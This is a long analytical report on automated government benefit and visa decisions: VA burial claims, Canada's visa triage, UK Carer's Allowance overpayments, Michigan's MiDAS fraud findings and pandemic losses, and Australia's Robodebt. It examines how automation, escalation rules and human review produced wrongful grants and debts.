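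The inspectors sampled 150 automated claims decided between January 2023 and March 2024, all from eligible people with a funeral bill on file, because transport costs were most likely to arise in those claims. They estimated that 83% of about 12,500 such claims contained an error and that 16% left the family underpaid, by $1.9 million in total. Because of how the sample was chosen, 83% is not the error rate for all burial claims. In the same sample, the system handled about 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly.

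| Problem with the transport claim | Estimated claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System refused it instead of transferring it | 4,000 | VA paid before the inspectors' review |
| VA never paid, despite supporting evidence | 1,300 | Families lost about $743,000 |
| Letter contained no decision on transport | 4,700 | Families did not learn the outcome |

Some claims had more than one of these problems.

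The 1,300 unpaid claims are the most troubling for an escalation rule. One veteran's child left the transport question blank but enclosed a bill that included $495 for transport. The system paid the burial allowance but did not pay the transport costs or transfer the claim. VA corrected the error about 19 months later, after the inspectors pointed it out. The claimant had received a payment and a letter granting it, so the claim looked like a success.

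But part of that decision was adverse, because VA withheld money the claimant was entitled to. A rule that classifies the whole claim as granted or refused will miss such partial refusals. To catch them, the system has to check each item the claimant may be owed and treat a missing decision as a possible refusal.

The system also relied on the form even when the evidence contradicted it. In an estimated 900 claims, the family answered "no" when asked whether they were responsible for transport costs but sent a bill that included them. Staff disagreed about how they would have handled such a claim. One manager said they would have paid it because the bill proved the cost and the long form confuses people. VA first defended the refusals as consistent with its policy, then told its offices in December 2024 that such a bill could count as a claim.

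VA's monthly quality checks first picked up errors from the new law in March 2023, but the repair took until August. Staff then reworked about 5,600 claims, finishing in February 2024. Staff had reported the missing decisions in letters in 2022 and were still waiting for a repair in December 2024. VA OIG had closed both of its recommendations by September 2025.

### Whether a case without automatic approval arrives already marked

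Even when the transfer works, it may influence the person who receives the case. Canada's visitor-visa system is a useful example because its software approves eligibility but never refuses. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system can assess simple files for eligibility 87% faster. The system sorts the other files by complexity for officers to decide, and it sends a share of its approvals for full human review. The department started with applications from China and India in 2018 and added all other countries in January 2022.

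Officers may learn to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning. Suppose 150 of 1,000 applications deserve refusal, and the system approves the eligibility of 500 applicants, including 10 of those 150. Of the 500 files left for officers, 140 deserve refusal, which raises the share from 15% to 28%. These figures are invented, but any system that is good at picking out safe cases will raise the share. An officer who notices the increase may become more suspicious of every file, although 360 of the 500 applicants should get a visa.

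How much officers know about the sorting therefore matters. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the department's published impact assessment in *Is This Not Enough?*, a University of Toronto study. According to that assessment, officers see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis of a file. The file therefore carries no explicit mark, but officers can still infer the result, because a file that needs a full eligibility decision is usually one the system did not approve. The approvals sent for checking are exceptions, which make the inference slightly less reliable. The staff in Philadelphia could draw the same inference about the death claims that VA's rules fail to grant.

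The Canadian department appears to recognise the risk. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) says the department trains officers to understand that a missing automatic approval does not mean they should refuse. Since 2023, the department has also used a separate tool that finds patterns in confirmed cases of misuse and helps identify applications that may need more verification. The department says this tool's results do not go directly to the officers who decide, and that a two-step human process guards against refusals based only on a flag.

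Immigration lawyers are less confident. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Yameena Ansari said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified their file, and that the records they can obtain include no simple note of whether the system played a part. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argued that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file flagged as high-risk. Yet she had seen risk language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. That could mean that flags rarely influence officers, or that their influence isn't recorded.

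Das and colleagues also collected more than 3,200 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. About 5% fell into groups specifically about visitor visas. Applicants tried to work out how much money they needed in the bank and whether a US visa would speed up the process. One described a friend who had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover and received a refusal citing insufficient funds. The posts are good evidence that applicants cannot tell why they failed, but they don't show how officers treat sorted and unsorted files. The study's conclusion that straightforward applicants gain the most time is plausible, but it is based on the system's design rather than measured waiting times.

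There is reason to suspect that cases reach officers already marked by the sorting, but there is no measurement of the effect. New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the sorting leads to uneven outcomes. The department could measure the effect by giving officers similar files with and without prior sorting and comparing how often they refuse.

### When a wrongful grant becomes a debt

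When an agency reclaims a wrongful grant, most of the loss moves from taxpayers to the claimant. This has happened on a large scale with Carer's Allowance, a UK benefit of £83.30 a week for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. In 2025/26 a carer could earn up to £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earned a penny more lost the whole week's allowance.

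Carer's Allowance does not have a refusals-only rule like the VA's. But once payments start, they continue every week unless somebody intervenes, so continued payment is in effect the outcome that staff don't review. The tax authority sends earnings data to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), and software raises an alert when a carer seems to have earned too much. An employee then has to examine the case, because the carer may have expenses to deduct or may already have reported the change.

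Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, found that staff processed only about half of these alerts between 2020/21 and 2023/24. DWP had justified the alert system by its expected savings, and could meet its savings target by processing half the alerts. Unprocessed alerts expired after 187 days, unless a new alert for the same person restarted the count. One alert stayed in the system for more than five years.

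Each week of delay added to the carer's debt. At the 2025/26 rate, someone who earned £1 too much every week would owe £167 after two weeks. After two years, they would owe £8,663 for £104 of excess earnings. In 2023/24 DWP identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, including 339 of more than £10,000. DWP detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five carers who combined the allowance with paid work between 2019 and 2024. It often added a £50 penalty for failing to report a change, and carers on this benefit received 46% of the civil penalties it issued in 2024/25.

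Sayce found reason to doubt that the software put the most promising alerts first, as it was supposed to. In 2024/25, staff raised the share of alerts they processed to 76%, and they detected or prevented an overpayment in 29% of the cases they investigated, compared with 30% the year before. If the ranking had worked well, the extra alerts should have pulled that figure down further. The alerts staff had previously left alone were probably about as likely to reveal an overpayment as the ones they had checked.

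Some of the payments were correctly granted. The regulations allow DWP to average earnings that fluctuate. A carer who earned £250 one week and £130 the next would average £190, which is under the limit, but without averaging she would lose the first week's allowance. In its *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, DWP accepted that its guidance on averaging had not accurately reflected the law between 2015 and summer 2025. Where staff should have averaged a carer's earnings but did not, the original payment may have been correct, which would make the debt the wrongful adverse decision.

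Other debts overstated the loss to the state. About two thirds of people on Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit that falls by a pound for every pound of the allowance. If a carer on both benefits was not entitled to the allowance, DWP had probably paid her too little Universal Credit for the same weeks. Its computer systems did not offset the two amounts, and Sayce heard of carers who had repaid debts that the unpaid Universal Credit should have partly or fully covered.

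In November 2025 the government accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 detailed recommendations in full or in part. It had already funded DWP to clear the backlog and process every new alert. According to *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer’s Allowance*, DWP would review 212,000 overpayments affecting 185,000 carers. Public Sector Executive's *New review to support thousands of carers with debts* reports that tens of thousands of carers should have their debts reduced, cancelled or refunded. The work was still under way on 19 October 2026, when a minister said in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) that carers awaiting reassessment did not need to do anything. Replacing the all-or-nothing earnings limit with a gradual reduction is probably several years away because it depends on new computer systems.

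VA does not normally create a debt when its own administrative error caused the overpayment, according to Hillan Sosa, an adviser interviewed by WHQR (2026), a North Carolina radio station. Sayce recommended similar treatment for carers whose overpayments resulted from DWP's unclear rules. An agency can more easily justify leaving grants unreviewed if it absorbs the cost of its own wrongful grants. If it reclaims the money, a late check can harm the claimant more than an early refusal would have.

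## Fraud findings issued without review in Michigan

VA's software could grant a survivor's claim but left refusals to staff, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency automated its harshest decisions against claimants. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to rule that claimants had committed fraud, fine them and collect the money, in most cases without an employee looking at the file.

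The agency wanted MiDAS to save money. It owed the federal government almost $4 billion after the 2008 recession, and auditors had told it that staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud. Bridge Michigan reported in 2020 that this hesitation may have cost between $158 million and $278 million in overpayments over three years. The state cut more than 500 agency jobs in the year it launched the system.

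### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

MiDAS compared claimants' reported earnings with their employers' records. Employers reported pay by the quarter, but benefits depend on weekly earnings, so the agency asked them for a weekly breakdown. If an employer did not supply one, MiDAS spread the quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

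Suppose a shop assistant earns $780 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits of $250 a week for the other eight. She truthfully reports no earnings while claiming. Her employer reports $3,900 for the quarter, which MiDAS averages to $300 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in every week she claimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme used annual income in a similar way to infer earnings.

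The mismatch produced a flag, which led to a questionnaire. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals court ruling, describes multiple-choice questions sent to claimants' online accounts without explaining the suspicion. The software found fraud if the claimant did not return the questionnaire or gave certain answers, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). One answer that could lead to an accusation, "I needed the money", was still an option in March 2020.

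Failing to answer the agency's questions is weak evidence of fraud, because an honest person who never sees them won't answer either. Some of the claims dated back to 2007, and many of the claimants had not dealt with the agency for six years or more.

After a fraud finding, the claimant had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest. The shop assistant would owe $2,000 in benefits and $8,000 in penalties. According to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, the agency sent many decisions to old addresses and treated a decision as final if nobody appealed within 30 days, even if the claimant had never received it. It could then garnish the claimant's wages and intercept her tax refunds.

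Money collected from innocent claimants counted the same as money recovered from real fraud in the totals that made the system seem to work. The agency recovered $63 million in overpayments in its first quarter with MiDAS, twice as much as in the quarter before. A state fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

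### What the agency found when it looked again

In 2016 the agency re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* reported that December. It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

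Wage averaging accounted for 72% of those reversals. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and got new information. In 7.5%, the agency already had information that had arrived after the decision.

The final figures appeared that August in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover fraud penalties that claimants had not appealed.

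| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the combined total. Claimants had not appealed the rest, yet the agency eventually decided that 70% of those findings were wrong.

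A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that most claimants whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In those cases, the original payment was a wrongful grant and the fraud penalty was a wrongful adverse decision. But the agency had an interest in presenting the reversals this way, and the explanation is hard to reconcile with its own May figures. If it found fraud only by averaging wages and the employer never supplied weekly figures, it had little basis for claiming an overpayment.

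### Reconciling the published totals

Accounts of MiDAS give very different numbers of victims, partly because they treat counts of cases as counts of people.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | Roughly the number of findings reversed in the first review (93% of 22,427 is about 20,900) |
| 40,000 | People in the roughly 50,000 cases under review in May 2017, whether or not the finding was wrong |
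| 40,195 | Cases the computer decided alone, in the final count |
| 49,910 | People accused, in the final count |
| 53,633 | Cases flagged as fraud, as reported in December 2016 |

The figures 40,000 and 40,195 are similar only by coincidence. Kohl writes that the system wrongly accused 40,000 people, as does Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That may be about right, since 44,100 reversed cases could involve roughly that many people, but the agency's figure of 40,000 included people whose fraud findings it later confirmed. Both also give a 93% error rate for the system, but that rate comes from the first batch of fully automated cases. If the final count includes that batch, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining automated findings.

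The agency's count of cases with staff involvement fell from about 28,000 in May to 22,589 in August, while its overall total rose by more than 12,000. Its August announcement explained neither change, so the boundary between "automated" and "staff-involved" cases is less certain than the exact figures make it appear.

### Why the two reversal rates do not measure human review

The error rate was 85% in cases the computer decided alone and 44% in cases it referred to investigators, but the investigators' work may not explain the whole difference. The computer did not refer cases at random, and the ones it referred may have contained more real fraud, or more evidence of it, before anyone opened them.

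The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty. It did not count cases in which an investigator cleared the claimant, so the figures omit the errors that investigators caught. The published rates are therefore consistent with investigators catching most of the wrong accusations or none of them. If 85% of the referred accusations were wrong to begin with, investigators would have had to catch about 86% of the wrong ones to reduce that share to 44%, assuming they never cleared anyone guilty. If only 44% were wrong to begin with, the same result would mean that investigators caught none.

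The May figures do show an error that staff failed to stop. Investigators used the same averaged wages as the computer, and those averages led to reversals in 34% of the staff-involved cases reviewed by then. Another 13% were reversed for other reasons. An investigator who accepted the averaged figure could read the whole file carefully and still confirm a false accusation. Phoning the employer for the weekly figures would have tested the accusation, though the agency found that employers often failed to provide them.

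### Notices, appeals and the return to staff decisions

Michigan's auditor general published two audits in 2016. The first, in February, found that judges had affirmed the agency's decision in only 8% of fraud appeals and 21% of other appeals, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The remaining 92% of fraud appeals included dismissals and cases the judge sent back, as well as reversals. People who appeal also differ from people who don't, so 92% is not the error rate for all fraud findings. The appeal results were still a strong warning, but they reached the agency late because of a backlog of appeals, which had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

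The second audit, in April, concerned the notices. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the agency had to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the auditor found that inadequate notice in 2014 had prevented people from appealing in time. Appeals were the only check on a fully automated finding, so the poor notices also hid errors from the people who could have exposed them.

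The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Since then, trained staff have had to make each finding, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. The legislature wrote the change into law in December 2016 and later cut the penalty from 400% to 100%.

Michigan continued to collect old debts after it ended automatic fraud findings. Bridge Michigan reported on Felicia Christian, who received $2,500 in benefits in late 2014 after losing a job as an assistant teacher. MiDAS flagged her for fraud, and the agency told her she owed nearly $100,000, far more than the fourfold penalty alone can explain. According to her lawyers, judges cleared her in 2018 and 2019. When she lost work again in the pandemic, the agency took nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards a debt of almost $2,600.

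### The lawsuits and the $20 million settlement

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in state court in 2015, arguing that it had taken their property without due process. The parties first disputed whether the claimants had given notice in time. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the harm began when the agency seized a refund or garnished wages, as Fort Hood (2020) explains for the state's Court of Appeals in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. An earlier starting point, such as the date of the fraud notice, would have penalised people for not reacting to a letter they might never have seen.

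In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights if state law offered no other remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) described this as the court's first such ruling. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn, and the Court of Claims approved it in January 2024.

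About 3,000 people share the settlement, according to Carr. That is an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. They are a small fraction of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed. One likely reason is that the agency had often collected nothing. In its May 2017 report, it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, separately from the later settlement.

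Claimants also filed a federal lawsuit against officials and the companies that helped build MiDAS. The Sixth Circuit's 2019 ruling let one due-process claim proceed. The court described the fraud findings as made without human involvement, but the agency later counted an investigator as involved in more than a third of them. This difference may be because the court was considering the claimants' allegations at that early stage.

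### Billions in wrongful payments during the pandemic

Five years after MiDAS stopped issuing fraud findings by itself, the same agency made the opposite error on a far larger scale. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that the agency paid between $8.4 billion and $8.51 billion in potentially fraudulent claims from March 2020 through September 2021, about a quarter of the $34.5 billion it paid out in that period (Michigan Public, 2021). Deloitte attributed $2.8 billion to impostors using other people's identities and $5.7 billion to claimants who probably lied about their circumstances.

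A state audit in January 2023 gave a larger figure, $10.2 billion, for payments to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible. The audit covered a longer period, and an ineligible person may have applied honestly, so the two estimates should not be added.

New unemployment claims had risen from about 5,000 a week to a peak of more than 388,000. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) weakened several checks on payments just as criminals began targeting unemployment programmes across the country. The agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020) summarises Deloitte's findings on the causes, and its *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) adds dates for the investigators.

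| Check | What happened in spring 2020 | When it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fraud screening | From 5 April, a sequencing error let first payments go out before the screening ran | 19 May |
| Filters that selected claims for review | The agency switched many of them off in April | 22 May |
| Ten working days for employers to dispute a claim | The agency suspended the wait | 24 September |
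| Investigations Division | The agency moved all its staff to other work from 28 March | Partly on 22 May, fully in January 2021 |

The sequencing error was systematic and affected decisions that no person reviewed. Developers introduced it while adapting the software for new federal programmes. For more than six weeks, a person could file a claim and receive a first payment the same day, before any fraud check. The other three changes were deliberate. The agency also let people backdate claims and confirm their identity by phone.

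Neither account divides the losses among these causes. The sequencing error probably mattered most for losses to impostors, since the screening would have flagged suspicious claims before the first payment. It explains less of the larger sum that went to real claimants who gave false information. An employer's reply might have exposed that information, but the new federal programmes also covered self-employed people, who often had no employer to ask.

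The losses fell sharply once the checks returned. Payments to likely impostors dropped from 9.7% of benefits between March and October 2020 to 0.46% over the following year, and likely misrepresentation fell from 20.1% to 0.11%, according to WGVU News (2021). The checks explain only part of the drop, because the first wave of criminal attacks and the rush of new claims had also eased. The agency also says that 99.54% of impostor fraud occurred in the pandemic's first 90 days, but that figure looks like a mistake. It equals 100% minus 0.46%, and the 0.46% is a share of later benefits, not of all impostor fraud.

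### Whether the earlier reform was to blame

The audits do not attribute these losses to the 2015 reform. That reform required staff to make fraud findings, but it still let the agency screen claims automatically and hold suspicious payments, and the agency was doing both in early 2020. The main lapses date from March and April of that year, and Deloitte tied them to the pressure to pay people quickly. Other states also stopped waiting to hear from employers, and federal investigators estimated that fraudsters had probably taken more than $76 billion nationally.

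The agency switched off its filters because it feared they were catching too many legitimate claims, and memories of the MiDAS scandal may have strengthened that fear. The agency's director at the time, Steve Gray, had helped expose the false fraud findings as a lawyer for claimants. But agencies without Michigan's history faced the same trade-off, and there is no direct evidence that the scandal changed the decision.

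The reform also did not protect honest claimants from a new kind of adverse decision. By July 2020 the system had flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million pandemic claims for possible fraud and frozen payments for weeks or months. The agency had resolved 445,000 of them by 6 July, though it did not disclose how many were fraudulent. Gray told Bridge Michigan, "We didn't stop payments because we thought they'd necessarily committed fraud." That distinction mattered under a rule that required staff to review accusations of fraud, but it did not help a tenant waiting for rent money. Within a few months, the agency had paid criminals without checking them and had also stopped paying honest people before establishing that anything was wrong.

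Some recipients later risked having to repay the money. In July 2021 the agency told about 700,000 people that it had to check their eligibility again. In 2022 it approved more than 76,000 waivers, worth $555 million, so people did not have to repay money they had not been entitled to. In those cases the state or federal government absorbed the loss, unlike with most of the Carer's Allowance overpayments.

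### The replacement system in 2026

Michigan chose Deloitte in November 2022 to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. The new system, MiUI, took over employers' tax accounts in February 2026 and launched fully on 9 November. It automates routine procedures so that staff can spend more time on complex claims, according to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026). State law requires staff to review fraud accusations, so the requirement still applies under the new software.

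Since the changeover, claimants must confirm their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks, and some may receive notices that they did so late. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that the agency has promised to review each situation individually and expects to excuse the delay, or find that there was none, in most cases. The agency has also asked workers to respond promptly to any fact-finding questionnaire. Under MiDAS, an unanswered questionnaire was enough for a finding of fraud, so claimants will be safer if staff contact those who do not reply before stopping their benefits.

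## Debts that stand unless the claimant objects

Michigan's agency could find fraud because a claimant had not answered a questionnaire. Similarly, under Australia's Robodebt scheme, if someone did not explain a difference between two sets of income records, the government estimated their earnings and demanded money back. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, wanted as few employees as possible to handle a case before the debt took effect. It piloted the scheme in 2015, put it online in September 2016 and stopped raising debts solely from the estimates in November 2019.

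### From manual checks to automatic debts

For years before Robodebt, the department compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office, and treated a difference as a reason to investigate. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later described this process in an overview, which a law blog reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Staff picked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before the department could raise a debt, an officer had to read the file, contact the person and, if the difference remained, require the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

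That process escalated every proposed debt but did not act on most of the differences, so some people probably kept money they were not entitled to. Robodebt reversed this when the government approved a plan to act on 866,857 differences from three financial years, under which each debt would stand unless the person disproved it.

A letter told the person to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure. If they did not reply, or could not document a different figure, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, treated anything paid above that amount as an overpayment and could add a 10% penalty. The department deducted the debt from current benefits. It asked former recipients to agree to repayments, and sent debt collectors or took tax refunds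 if they did not respond.

People who cooperated could also end up with a debt. Many logged on and confirmed the employer's annual total because it was correct, with no warning that the department would spread it over months when they had not worked.

By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews in the first online phase, 681,292 in the phase that began in early 2017 and 247,459 in the last phase, which began in October 2018. At the earlier rate, those 1.15 million reviews would have taken about 57 years.

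The expansion also made each proposed debt more likely to be wrong. Staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files for each of those years, and the Commission thought they had probably found most of the overpaid money. The remaining people were therefore less likely to owe anything. This made checking debts more useful, but the department stopped doing it at that point.

### How averaging invents income

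Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging divides the A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 of income to every fortnight.

To turn this into a debt, assume a simple benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rates were more complicated.)

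| Each fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$100 if she had claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$350 if she had claimed | A$350 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights. She would owe A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty, although every payment was correct. Averaging also understates her income for the months she worked, but that doesn't reduce the debt, because she received no benefit in those months.

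Errors like this are likely whenever people claim benefits for only part of a year, as many do. An expert who reported to the Commission explained in The Conversation that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. MiDAS averaged wages over a quarter, but Robodebt often averaged them over a whole year, during which a person's circumstances were more likely to change.

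Averaging can also understate a debt. If the same woman had received the full benefit all year and hidden her earnings, she would owe A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she worked, or A$5,850. Averaging would give A$200 for each of 26 fortnights, or A$5,200, because it would apply the A$100 allowance in twice as many fortnights. The method could therefore undercharge someone who had hidden income, and also produce a false debt for someone who had reported everything.

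The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). Averaging almost never gave the right amount, but the figure includes differences of any size and in either direction, so it does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

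### Why so few people corrected the figures

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* records the Commission's conclusion that, at full scale, about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averages. The share was higher in the first online phase, where 76% of people, or 99,404, had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017.

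Many claimants had no realistic chance to object. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. It asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online, and its debt notices did not explain the calculation.

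The department's employees could not always correct the errors either. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that the system was counting some income twice because it failed to match employers' names. The worker also alleged that officers were not allowed to compare the automated results with evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the claims but introduced a manual check. The Commission took the check as an implicit admission that some of them were justified.

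The online system worked so badly that the department later brought in large numbers of short-term contractors and labour-hire workers to cope with enquiries. Even then, it used averaging in between 52% and 66% of its debt calculations from 2017/18 to 2019/20. The new workers followed the same rule about what counted as evidence, so, like Michigan's investigators, they could handle a case carefully and still confirm a false figure. The old process had protected people by requiring officers to get real pay records, and Robodebt did not bring back that requirement when it restored some of the staffing.

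### What the Royal Commission found about legality

The central legal finding of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) was that Australian law based these benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, which an average could not prove. Averaging could be legitimate if other evidence showed that the person had earned a steady wage. Before Robodebt, staff had used it occasionally, often with the person's agreement.

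In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the minister signed a brief acknowledging that the law would need to change. By March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

After public criticism in early 2017, Social Services obtained new internal advice that the department could use averaging as a last resort. The Commission found this advice wrong. It is also doubtful that averaging was a last resort in practice. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, told the Commission that staff used averaging after two failed attempts to contact someone. The department still had legal powers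 to ask the employer.

The penalty had even less support. It required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, but the department assumed this from the averaged debt.

The Commission called the removal of the human element at the outset "a key factor in the harm it did". It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman concluded that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the information available. Ministers cited that report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

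### How 431 rulings left the scheme in place

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision. Between 2016 and 2022, it made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as evidence of a debt and about 114 that accepted it, according to Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The tribunal therefore questioned averaging in about 79% of these cases. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister gave the first figure as 424 rather than 431, without explaining the difference. The Canberra Times reports that the Commission found the 114 decisions accepting averaging had not considered the relevant law, which weakens their support for the practice.

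Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, made the best-known ruling on 8 March 2017. He had asked the department to address the legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averages could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain, in effect returning one person's case to the old manual process.

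The department could comply with that order and continue the scheme because of how the tribunal worked. The first tier heard benefit cases in private, normally with only the claimant present, and did not publish its decisions. A second tier heard further appeals with both sides present and usually published the result. By accepting a defeat at the first tier, the department lost one debt but avoided the risk that an appeal would lead to a public ruling against the whole method.

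In May 2018 one official recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena", and Social Services discontinued an appeal. Carney told the Commission that in his nearly 40 years at the tribunal, the department had usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake (The New Daily, 2023).

The department's lawyers repeatedly concluded that the adverse rulings contained no legal error and so gave no ground for appeal. Yet the department kept using averaging, on the basis that tribunal members did not all reject it. It also did not tell members in later cases about the earlier rulings or its decision not to appeal them. Members who might have followed Carney's reasoning often had no way to know about it, and the department then used the disagreement among members as its reason to continue.

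Bundy admitted she had not read Carney's ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all of the roughly 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than one a week per person, although the staff had other work. But the number of decisions does not explain the failure, because the branch had already picked out the important ones. In April and May 2017 Bundy sent the department's chief counsel summaries of tribunal cases about the scheme, and the May version included Carney's ruling with a note that there were no grounds for appeal.

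Appeals also covered very few of the debts. Carney estimated in an interview with the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Mortgage Business reported that more than 400,000 people had unlawful debts, and the 431 adverse rulings equal about 0.1% of that number. By either measure, almost everyone depended on the department to apply the rulings more widely.

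Carney had more influence after he left the tribunal. In 2018 he published his legal argument in an article, which helped persuade Social Services to seek outside advice. The solicitors' draft, which arrived in August 2018, also concluded that averaging was not permissible. Social Services paid for the advice but neither had it finalised nor acted on it.

Two court cases in 2019 forced a change. In the first, the department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt soon after she sued, and later tried to end the case by reducing the debt to zero. The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, then confirmed that averages alone could not establish a debt. In the second case, Deanna Amato's, the government agreed to a court declaration to the same effect. It announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, more than two and a half years after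 Carney's ruling. About four in five of the scheme's reviews were in phases that began in 2017 or later.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's later remark that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing them.

### Refunds, settlements and the final cost

The published totals overlap, so they cannot simply be added.

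| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A$1.73 billion | Unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people |
| A$1.751 billion | Debts the government wrote off |
| A$746 million | Refunds to about 381,000 people |
| A$1.2 billion | The 2020 class action settlement, as the press usually describes it |
| A$475 million | Further compensation the government agreed to in September 2025 |

The first two totals are so close that the amount written off probably includes debts people had already repaid, in which case adding the refunds would count that money twice. The A$1.2 billion settlement, a figure given in The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023), also consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts. The 2025 agreement instead provided new compensation, after evidence from the Royal Commission led the claimants to reopen their case.

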